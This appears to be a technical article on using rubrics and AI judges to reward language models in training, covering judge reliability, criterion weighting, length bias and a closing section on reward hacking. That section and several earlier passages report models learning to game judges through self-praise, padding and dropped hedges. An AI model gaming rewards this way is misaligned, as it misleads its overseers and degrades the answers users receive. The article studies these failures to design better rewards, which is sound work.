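A graded scale relies on the judge to pick the description that fits and then report its number. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this by reversing the numbers but not the descriptions, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted each reversed score $s$ back to the usual direction as $6-s$. A judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score as before.

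Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal rubric a second time. Their measure is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that stay the same on a plain repeat and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ the share that stay the same after reversal and conversion. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini kept 90.1% of its scores on a repeat but only 65.2% after reversal, so $\Delta$ was about 0.25. For GPT-5.4 it was only 0.04. Seven judges on five benchmarks made 35 combinations, and in 34 of them reversal changed more scores than a repeat did.

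Checkable criteria were mostly less affected. For six of the seven judges, the least affected quality of a summary was whether its claims followed from the source text, and the most affected was coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues offer the link to checkability only as a hypothesis, since safety was among the most affected capabilities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

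Averaging scores from the usual scale, where higher is better, and the reversed scale brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, by at most 0.04 in rank correlation, but it requires scoring each response twice. For a training run, it is probably enough to use the usual scale and try the reversed one on a sample before choosing a judge. Kim and colleagues did not test yes-or-no verdicts.

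In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reported that a criterion's text alone predicts the judge's verdict. They trained a classifier on HealthBench criteria and the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without showing it the answers being judged. The classifier predicted verdicts on new criteria better than chance, even after they corrected for the unequal numbers of passes and fails.

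This result alone doesn't show that the judge ignores the answers. Most answers use clear language and few give an exact dose, so anyone could guess a perfect judge's verdicts better than chance without reading the answers. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the judge more directly. For 493 criteria, they had a language model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

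Those numbers probably make the judge look worse than it was. Another small model wrote the test answers and may not always have produced what Bagaria and colleagues wanted, although they checked for quality. Reversing a criterion also doesn't always reverse the correct verdict, since an answer that never mentions ice fails both "warns against ice" and "recommends ice". Even so, a judge that misses most deliberate reversals is not suitable for training.

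### What splitting criteria costs

Dixit and Hosseini split bundled criteria into separate ones, divided each bundle's points equally among the parts, and regraded the same medical answers. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points out of 100 on the affected conversations, because answers now earned partial credit. Splitting criteria that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because an answer that gave one item had previously earned full credit. The effect is reversed for penalties. An answer that commits one of four listed faults loses the whole penalty before the split and only a quarter of it afterwards.

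The ranking of the six models Dixit and Hosseini compared did not change. However, training compares individual answers to the same question, and they did not test whether the ranking of those answers changes. They recommend splitting bundles, but acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what the criterion's author meant. If the burn criterion about warning signs became three criteria, an answer would have to list all three signs for full credit, and training would push the model to do so.

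Splitting can also give credit for bad advice. Suppose the clinician wants 20 minutes under cool running water, and the writer splits this into "mentions running water" and "gives a time of 20 minutes". An answer that says "hold ice on the burn for 20 minutes, then rinse it under running water" meets both. The water and the time are only useful together, so they belong in one criterion, with a note that the 20 minutes must refer to the running water.

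When a requirement has several parts that are all necessary but easy to check separately, the judge can return a verdict on each, and a program can award the points only if all of them pass. This prevents the judge from overlooking a missing part and gives no credit for partial answers. But it also makes correct answers more likely to lose their points, since one mistaken verdict is enough. If the judge correctly recognises each of three parts 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a fully correct answer gets its points only 86% of the time.

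More criteria require more verdicts, and more calls if each criterion is judged separately. They also tend to overlap. The same sentence may earn credit under both "Recommends cool water" and "advises against very cold water", which gives it more weight than the rubric's writer intended. For the same reason, the parts of a split criterion should share its original weight rather than each receive all of it.

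### Testing a criterion before training

Before their main experiment, Han and Kim checked that every judge could tell clearly good answers from clearly bad ones. Such a check can catch a broken prompt or an inadequate judge, but it usually misses a loosely worded criterion. Answers that nearly meet a criterion are a better test of its wording.

1. Write one answer that plainly meets the criterion, one that plainly doesn't, and a near miss for each of the three common errors. For "states that the reader should not put ice on the burn", the near misses could be "ice can be painful" (part of a warning), "use cool water, not very cold water" (an implied warning) and "be careful about what you put on a burn" (the right topic only). For a penalty such as "recommends a harmful remedy", include an answer that mentions butter in order to warn against it.
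2. Keep the answers similar in length and tone, so that a change of verdict must come from the content.
3. Ask someone who knows the subject to mark the answers without seeing the intended verdicts. If that person disagrees with the writer, rewrite the criterion before involving the judge.
4. Run the judge several times with the same prompt and the same full rubric that training will use. Read its explanations for any near miss that it credits.
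5. Add a decision rule or a marked example to deal with the error, then test again with new near misses. The judge may recognise the old ones from the prompt without having learned where the boundary is.
6. Score a group of real answers from the model that is about to be trained. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggests that a model should fail about half of a rubric's criteria. As with clear language in the worked example, a criterion on which all the answers get the same verdict may still be worth keeping.

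## Weighting and combining the criteria

Even if the judge gets every verdict right, the verdicts still have to be combined into one score, and the weights can change which answer scores higher. In the burn example, answer B advises cool running water, answer C says when to see a doctor and warns against ice, and both use clear language. If the water criterion has a weight of 3, C earns 5 points out of 8 (0.625) and B earns 4 (0.5). If it has a weight of 5, B earns 6 out of 10 (0.6) and C earns 5 (0.5).

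The change moves B's advantage from −0.2 to 0.2 and C's from 0.2 to −0.2, so training now encourages B and discourages C, even though the answers and verdicts haven't changed. The two tie at a weight of 4. A weight sets the trade-off between criteria, and this one depends on whether someone with a fresh burn would be worse off following B or C. A clinician can judge that more easily than they can rate the importance of water from 1 to 5.

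### Which faults an answer can offset

Specialists in educational measurement call a weighted sum compensatory, because a strong result on one part makes up for a weak result on another. Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate must reach a minimum on every part, as when a driving licence requires passing both a theory test and a road test. Many schemes mix the two. The College Board's essay rubric, for example, adds up points but withholds one from essays whose errors interfere with communication.

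The table applies five rules to the four burn answers, with the original weights and with answer A also recommending butter.

| Rule | A (with butter) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with a penalty of 2 for a harmful remedy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Judge's overall score out of 10 (invented, as before) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, with a veto on harmful remedies | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
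| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict dominance | undecided against all | beats D | beats D | loses to B and C |

Under a weighted sum, an answer with enough strengths can offset any fault. Each added criterion that rewards including something gives an answer more points to set against a false claim. When the judge gives a single overall score instead, it decides which strengths offset which faults, and it may excuse a false claim in an answer that sounds confident.

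A veto sets the reward to zero when an answer commits a particular fault. Nothing can offset that fault, but other faults can still be offset. In the burn group, the veto gives A an advantage of −1.2, without the designer having to work out that an ordinary penalty would need to be nearly 5. It also ranks A below D, which gives no useful advice.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, meeting some criteria can't make up for failing another, but an answer with one omission gets the same score as an answer with five. In this example, every answer fails at least one criterion, so they all get the same score and the group provides no training signal.

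Under strict dominance, one answer beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This needs no weights, but it leaves four of the six pairs undecided, and the training algorithm needs a number for every answer. Dominance is more useful as a check on a weighted sum. B dominates D, so any positive weights will rank B above D, while the order of B and C depends on the weights chosen.

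### Vetoes and minimum standards in training

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used vetoes to counter reward hacking. Early in training, their model learned to exploit particular criteria. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types and wrote a separate rubric describing them. They applied this rubric as a constraint in later stages and report that training then ran longer and more stably. Their system can also give diminishing returns on a criterion above a threshold, which limits how much strength on one criterion can offset weakness on others.

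*CARE* (2026) writes the veto as a product:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{c} s_c$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, and $s_c$ is 1 if the answer respects veto criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. Violating any one veto criterion makes the whole reward zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to omissions. Its rubrics for questions about images divide criteria into essential and additional. An answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or earns only partial credit on two or more essential criteria. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum. If water were essential in the burn rubric, B would keep its 0.5 and C would drop to zero. B would then rank first without any weight being raised, but C would get the same reward as D despite its two useful warnings.

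A gentler rule makes the credit for one criterion depend on another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) connects the criteria in a graph and adjusts each score based on the scores it depends on. For example, an answer that never says to cool the burn should earn little credit for "Covers the burn after cooling it".

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules by training three models with each. The figures are averages over six benchmarks of general and scientific ability.

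| How the criterion scores were combined | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest criterion score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Sum, equal weights adjusted during training | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

The veto and the lowest-score rule did about 3 to 5 points worse than the fixed sums. However, these benchmarks mostly measure general quality, and a designer adds a veto to prevent a rare and serious fault. Losing a few points on average might be acceptable if it means never recommending butter. The weights GPT-4o chose did hardly better than equal weights, and slightly worse on the smallest model. Exact weights may matter little on average over thousands of questions but still reverse the order of answers to a particular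 question.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo et al., 2026) tested an all-or-nothing reward, given only when an answer satisfies the whole rubric, on six combinations of model and dataset. In all six, the trained model's rubric score was within 0.2 points of the untrained model's. On difficult HealthBench questions, the untrained models satisfied the whole rubric less than 5% of the time, so in many groups of 16 answers, every answer probably received zero reward.

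Conjunctive rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a perfect answer says "don't put butter on it" and the judge misreads this as recommending butter. A penalty of 2 lowers the answer's reward from 1.0 to 0.8, but a veto lowers it to zero. Vetoes therefore work best for a few serious faults that the judge identifies reliably. A designer can also have the judge check again before a veto takes effect, which adds little computation if violations are rare.

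### Judges that supply their own weights

A judge that gives an overall score also has to trade off criteria. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) showed how far these trade-offs could be from what a designer would choose. They had AI judges compare various models' answers with a baseline model's, scoring completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness before giving an overall score. The instructions set no priorities among the five criteria. Across four judges of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. The average correlation was 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

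These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall score, because they compare whole models and the five criteria were correlated with one another. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could have little influence on the ranking.

In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues edited every answer from the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. Making one important fact in each answer false lowered it by only 13%. The judge may have missed many of the false facts rather than given them little weight, but either way, training a model on its scores would have done little to discourage such errors. These judges are now old, and the effects may differ in size for current ones.

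In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied newer judges and asked whether the rubric supports a verdict at all. A rubric that lists the burn criteria without weights doesn't establish whether B or C is better, so a judge that names a winner has added a rule of its own. If the judge doesn't state that rule, Pan, Xia and colleagues call the result "silent value completion".

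To separate this problem from misreading, they first gave judges only a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, without the answers themselves. The instructions required strict dominance and banned weights and majority votes. Six open models, run without reasoning, correctly handled every pair with a dominant answer or an exact tie. But on 1,345 pairs where each answer was better on at least one criterion, so neither dominated, the models still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

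Many of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places. In 577 cases the judge chose the same answer in both orders, and that answer always won on more criteria. A judge that counts wins like this would prefer C to B by two criteria to one. Its preference would also depend on how finely the writer had divided the rubric, since splitting the water criterion into three would make B the winner.

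Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations, with 2 in 9,720 judgments on a similar test. But a reasoning judge still can't find a trade-off rule in a rubric that doesn't include one. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, compared real pairs of short answers with no rule for resolving conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicting cases, and in 119 of those it never explained why one answer's strengths outweighed the other's. With an explicit dominance rule, it named no winners, though the required output format also changed.

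When the judge picks a winner, its choice may match what the designer wants, but the designer can't tell which trade-off produced it or whether the judge will make the same trade-off next time.

A rubric can settle some conflicts without exact weights by giving a range for each weight. Pan, Xia and colleagues tested this on 30,425 comparisons of AI models in which people had scored four criteria and judged the models overall. Strict dominance decided 78.0% of the comparisons, and its result differed from the person's overall choice in 0.9% of the decided cases where the person had one. Letting each weight vary between 20% and 40%, and naming a winner only if every permitted set of weights gave the same result, decided another 2.5% of the comparisons, with a higher disagreement rate of 3.9%.

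Suppose clinicians agree only that water deserves between 3 and 5 points in the burn example, with the other weights fixed. Answers B and C tie when water is worth 4 points, so this range doesn't determine which one wins. If the clinicians agree that water deserves at least 5 points, B wins at any weight in that range.

Who assigns the criterion scores can matter much more than the rule that combines them. In another set of human comparisons, strict dominance contradicted a rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time on the same pairs when it used the average of three other raters' scores.

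### Nominal weight and influence on training

A criterion's nominal weight is the weight written in the rubric. Its effective weight, meaning its influence on the ranking, also depends on how much scores on that criterion vary. For example, if an essay counts for half the marks on an exam but nearly everyone gets 6 or 7 out of 10 for it, the multiple-choice questions decide the order of the candidates.

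For a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, an answer's advantage is the sum of one contribution from each criterion. Criterion $k$ contributes

$$\frac{w_k\,(g_{ik}-p_k)}{W\sigma}$$

to the advantage of answer $i$. Here $w_k$ is the weight, $g_{ik}$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, $p_k$ is the share of the group that meets it, $W$ is the total weight and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers meet the criterion or all fail it, $g_{ik}$ equals $p_k$ and the contribution is zero.

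Between these extremes, the typical size of the contribution is proportional to $w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. A criterion of weight 4 that only one answer in 16 meets therefore has about the same influence on the group as a criterion of weight 2 that half the answers meet (0.97 against 1.0), although the rarer criterion's influence is concentrated on the one answer that meets it.

Tyagi and colleagues measured how common unanimous verdicts are. On 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and a collection of questions about images, 17 to 26% of the criteria were met by every answer in a group, and another 20 to 33% were met by none. About half of the highest-weighted criteria also received unanimous verdicts. Within rubric categories, 45 to 51% of the weight was on criteria that could not affect training at that point.

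The advantage formula cancels the effect of any criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails, as it did for "uses clear language", so this doesn't mean half the training signal is lost. But the nominal weights are still a poor guide to what the model is learning. A rubric may give its highest weight to a difficult diagnosis that no answer contains, while training responds only to differences in formatting.

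Criteria that pass and fail together have the opposite effect. In the burn group, A and C mention both the doctor and the ice, while B and D mention neither, so the two criteria act as one with a weight of 4. That outweighs the 3 for water, which is why C beats B under the original weights. The rubric should keep both criteria because they are about different things, but the designer should be aware of their combined weight.

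Duplicate criteria have this effect in every group. If a writer adds "tells the reader to cool the burn" with a weight of 3, alongside the existing criterion about cool running water, B rises to 7 out of 11 (0.64) and C falls to 5 out of 11 (0.45). B now ranks above C, just as it would if the writer had doubled the weight of the water criterion. Comparing stored verdicts across many answers will reveal pairs of criteria that nearly always get the same verdict. A person must then read each pair to decide whether one criterion repeats the other.

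### Weights that change with the model's answers

Tyagi and colleagues multiply each human weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor rises when answers to the same question differ on the criterion and falls when they all pass or all fail. Each category of criteria keeps its share of the total weight. On difficult HealthBench questions, the average score of three models was 26.7 before training. Training raised it to 28.3 with fixed weights, 29.4 with equal weight for each category and 30.8 with the adjusted weights.

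A criterion can also separate answers because it is too vague to judge reliably. If the judge's verdicts are close to random, about half the answers will pass, and this method will raise the criterion's weight. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that any consistent bias in the verdicts also affects the weights. The limits on the factor reduce these distortions, but a criterion with a human weight of 2 can still count for more than one with a weight of 4.

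Other methods give more weight to criteria that answers tend to fail. Huang, Zhao and colleagues take this approach (last row of the table above), as does *CompoWorld* (2026) for models that carry out tasks with software tools. A criterion that almost no answer meets then gets the most weight, even though it separates few answers. *CompoWorld* points out that a criterion still has no effect when every answer fails it.

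Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each exam question as evidence about a candidate's ability. In their version, each answer has an unknown quality $z$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability that the answer meets the criterion is

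$$P = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 when quality equals difficulty. If $a$ is 1, an answer one unit above the difficulty meets the criterion 84% of the time, and an answer one unit below it 16% of the time. If $a$ is 0.2, the figures are 58% and 42%, so the verdict reveals little about quality.

A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the question and the criterion's wording. Yazdani and colleagues update this network from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the answer's pattern of passes and fails, assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. Two answers with the same point total can therefore get different rewards.

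Across four sets of rubrics, training Qwen3.5-4B this way satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than training on the weighted sum, and 0.8 points more than the method of Tyagi and colleagues. On two other models, the differences from the weighted sum were −0.2 and 0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so the evidence that the method produces better models is weak. The stronger argument for it may be that it requires less judging. It can select the most informative criteria to judge, and with half the criteria it came within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used them all.

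Item response theory assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, and Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics of that kind. Rubrics that mix presence and absence criteria can break the assumption, because answers can improve on one kind while getting worse on the other, as they did in the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues. Meeting a criterion such as "makes no false claims" then does little to predict how an answer scores on the others, so the method would probably give that criterion a low discrimination and less weight. Halo could have the opposite effect, because criteria scored under the influence of the judge's general impression agree with one another and would look highly informative.

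Duplicate criteria also remain a problem. Item response theory assumes that verdicts are independent of one another once quality is known, but Yazdani and colleagues found that similarly worded criteria were redundant more often than chance would explain.

### Explicit or delegated weights

A designer can inspect explicit weights to see why C beat B. Delegated weights exist only in the judge's behaviour, and a new version of the judge may change them without notice.

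Explicit weights also adapt poorly to individual cases. A fixed penalty for false statements deducts as much for getting the date of a first-aid manual wrong as for recommending butter for a burn, although a capable judge can tell that the second error is more serious. This may partly explain why the judge's overall score outperformed the one set of hand-picked weights that Gunjal and colleagues tried. Letting the judge combine the criteria also takes fewer calls than scoring each one separately, which is why *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses this approach.

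When real outcomes are available, a designer can fit the weights to them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) does this for programming agents, because the weights a stronger model assigns "can overemphasize secondary behaviors". It searches for the weights that come closest to ranking past attempts by their actual results, and varies the scores during the search so that the weights don't depend on small judging errors.

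Nobody has a record of how readers' burns healed, but experts' choices between pairs of answers could be used to set the weights instead, though more than a few would be needed. Pan, Xia and colleagues inferred ranges of weights from at most four conflicting comparisons per rater. These ranges determined a winner in 110 further pairs. The rater had a preference in 106 of those pairs, and that winner was wrong in 16 of them.

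For a rubric like the one on burns, a reasonable design is a veto on harmful remedies and explicit weights for everything else. The designer can test the weights on stored groups of answers by changing each one by a point or two and listing the pairs whose order reverses. In the worked example, raising water from 3 to 5 reverses only B and C, so a clinician needs to read only that pair. If the clinician prefers B for a fresh burn and C for one that is several hours old, no single weight can produce both rankings. The designer then needs different weights for the two situations, or a judge that reads the question and weighs the criteria itself.

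## Keeping length and style from passing for quality

Longer answers will tend to score higher on the burn rubric, even though no criterion requires a long answer, because each extra sentence is another chance to mention water, ice or a doctor. Essay examiners have known about a similar problem for decades and still argue over how much of it is a fault in the marking.

### How well length predicts an essay's mark

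An essay's length predicts its mark even when the scoring rubric doesn't mention length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 between the two. Word count alone explained 39% of the variation in essay scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test.

Part of the link between length and marks is legitimate. Developing an argument takes words, and a student who can write 400 words of a foreign language in half an hour is probably more fluent than one who writes 150. In one study of primary-school writing, length correlated at 0.62 with marks for meaning but only 0.09 with marks for grammar and spelling. If raters had simply been impressed by length, they would probably have raised the grammar marks too.

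Fleckenstein and colleagues studied 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss students to find how much of the link between length and score might not be legitimate. Length still predicted the trained professional raters' scores after accounting for the students' English proficiency. That could be bias, or it could reflect writing skills that the proficiency measures missed. The researchers then gave 84 trainee teachers a set of the essays in which length was unrelated to the professionals' scores. The trainees tended to give length less credit than the professionals had. Two earlier studies also found a slightly stronger link between length and score among experienced raters than among novices, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why raters reward length.

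The link between length and marks weakens when writers have more time. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, reports that length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in marks when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had three days. For an untimed psychology assignment with a limit of 1,250 words, the figure was 1.7%. This is probably because length shows how much a student could think of in 25 minutes, while anyone can fill the page with enough time. A language model can write a thousand words as easily as a hundred, so the length of its answers should reveal even less about its ability.

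### Scoring software that counted words

Older essay-scoring programs relied heavily on length. E-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scored organisation by counting parts such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and scored development by the average number of words in each part. Multiplying these two numbers gives the word count, at least until an essay reaches the maximum number of main points that e-rater recognised. Two ETS researchers found that they could replace both features with the essay's length.

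E-rater's other features included word length, how rare the vocabulary was, and how closely it matched that of high-scoring essays. Perelman argues that students could therefore gain marks with a five-paragraph template, long words and the expected buzzwords, whether or not the result made sense. ETS researchers conceded in 2006 that a program that scored essays by length alone would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with one another, though they wrote that such a system was clearly not valid.

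*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) studied how the essay-scoring program e-rater could misjudge essays if a high-stakes test relied on it alone. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that this research led later versions of the program to flag suspect essays. Perelman and students later built the BABEL Generator, a program that writes fluent nonsense, and its essays still earned high marks from several scoring programs. E-rater rewarded length and accepted up to 1,000 words, so Perelman and the students joined two generated essays for some submissions, reaching as many as 999 words.

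An AI judge can follow the meaning of a text, so plain nonsense is less likely to fool it. But training can favour length even when the judge makes no mistakes, because of how the rubric adds up points.

### When an added sentence earns reward

Suppose the model in training adds one sentence to an answer. For each presence criterion $k$ that the answer doesn't yet meet, let $q_k$ be the chance that the new sentence leads the judge to tick it, rightly or wrongly. For each absence criterion $j$ that the answer has respected so far, let $f_j$ be the chance that the sentence commits the fault, and $d_j$ the chance that the judge notices. Under a weighted sum, the sentence raises the expected reward if

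$$\sum_k w_k\, q_k \;>\; \sum_j |w_j|\, f_j\, d_j$$

The right side is zero if the rubric has no absence criteria, or if the judge never detects the faults those criteria cover. In either case, any sentence with a chance of earning credit is worth adding.

Answer B from the burn example recommends cool water but doesn't say when to see a doctor, a criterion with weight 2. The table compares three sentences the model might add to it. The old rubric has four presence criteria and a total weight of 8. The new one has a total weight of 11 and includes the criterion "includes material that does not help someone treat a mild burn", with weight −1. The probabilities are invented, for a judge that notices unhelpful material half the time.

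| Added sentence | Expected gain in points | Expected loss in points, new rubric | Change in reward, old rubric | Change in reward, new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor if the burn is on your face." | 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| "Serious burns may need medical care." | 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | +0.075 | +0.045 |
| A remark on the history of burn treatment | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | +0.005 | −0.037 |

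The old rubric rewards all three sentences, even the history. The new rubric discourages the history but still rewards the vague sentence about serious burns, because its 30% chance of wrongly earning 2 points outweighs a small chance of losing 1.

A yes-or-no absence criterion also deducts points only once. If the judge has already marked the answer down for unhelpful material, a second irrelevant sentence loses no more points, and even the history once again raises the score slightly. Likewise, under a yes-or-no criterion about false claims, an answer that already contains one can add more without losing further points.

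*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures these gains and losses by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes are no bigger than the effect of a simple paraphrase, about one point. An answer could therefore leave out the key advice, add one medical term and still score higher than the original.

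Training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of medical criteria made its answers four times as long. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that verbose text not bury the advice to seek care. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all of this scoring, though with criteria that physicians had written.

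### How much current judges favour length

A judge may also prefer longer answers for their own sake, on top of whatever the rubric rewards. In tests by Feuer and colleagues, older judges' scores followed style very closely, but measurements of newer judges conflict.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the lowest estimate of length bias. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert votes, and found a correlation below 0.011 between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. They used one set of judging instructions and one measure of the bias.

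*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers padded answers with filler. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answers (by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12). All five chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time when it was complete and the shorter one was cut off, so Claude and GPT-4o weren't simply ignoring length.

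Reward models, which predict preferences without reading a rubric, also differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares five of them on school mathematics problems. Four were more accurate when the correct solution was the concise one. Of these, the model with the largest gap was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth, based on the older DeBERTa model, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. When the researchers removed the length signal from the models, the fifth model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, so its high accuracy on them had come from favoring length.

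A designer can't assume that a judge prefers long answers. If it already prefers short ones, a length penalty would make that bias worse.

### What agreement with human labels can hide

High agreement with people's choices doesn't show that a judge is free of such biases, because surface features also predict many of those choices. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict the preferred answer in public test sets using only length, punctuation, formatting, short runs of characters and the number of hedging words. On the four sets of paired answers, it was right 55 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

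The program did best on MT-Bench, where it matched 67.4% of the human votes. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the voters were swayed by surface form or the better answers really did look different. The program also hadn't learned a general rule for picking good answers. It did much worse in the two cases where they could apply what it had learned on one set to another.

RewardBench tried to remove the advantage of length by limiting how long the right answers could be. But in the finished set, the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that merely prefers short answers scores above chance. RM-Bench came closest to chance, at 54.7%. It has answers written at three levels of style and compares right and wrong answers across all of them.

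These results make the near-zero correlation on MT-Bench harder to interpret. The 21 judges agreed with 79 to 85% of the human votes, excluding ties. If the human voters favor longer answers, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length. But the votes may instead depend on other surface features, such as formatting or wording.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges detect small but important changes. They edited scientific claims, and three people identified the edits that made a claim overstate its evidence. Seven judges, mostly small or cheap models, graded the claims. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it on only 31.9% of harmful ones. They detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, 23.5% of added intensifiers and 21.0% of deleted hedges.

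A model that learned during training to drop its hedges would therefore rarely lose points with such a judge. It might gain some if the rubric includes a criterion such as "gives clear, direct advice".

### Planted biases and when models exploit them

In ordinary training, researchers don't know exactly which biases a judge has, so they can't easily tell when a model starts exploiting one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, an environment that solves this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, and adds 0.5 if it does. The model is trained on the sum, but researchers can track the two scores separately.

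They trained Qwen3-4B eight times, once for each combination of four planted features and two tasks, HealthBench's medical questions and VerInstruct's detailed instructions. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus was clearly inflating the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached that point.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
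|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words, such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words, such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm or reassuring closing | not given | none seen |
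| HealthBench | Fixed format | not given | none seen |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It compares the odds that a successful answer has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally likely in both, while 0.53 means the odds for successful answers are about half those for unsuccessful ones.

Within each task, features with higher odds ratios came into use sooner. The researchers think this is because training makes successful answers more probable along with everything in them, so a feature common in good answers spreads before the bonus has had much effect, while one found mainly in poor answers is held back. But the early features had odds ratios close to 1, which means they were about as common in poor answers as in good ones. The results therefore fit the explanation for the late features better than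 the explanation for the early ones.

In the two runs without exploitation, the rewarded feature was rare for the task, such as a warm closing in an answer to technical instructions. The researchers suggest that the model hardly ever produced the feature and would have needed longer training to find it. A bonus that no answer in a group receives has no effect on training, just like a criterion that every answer fails.

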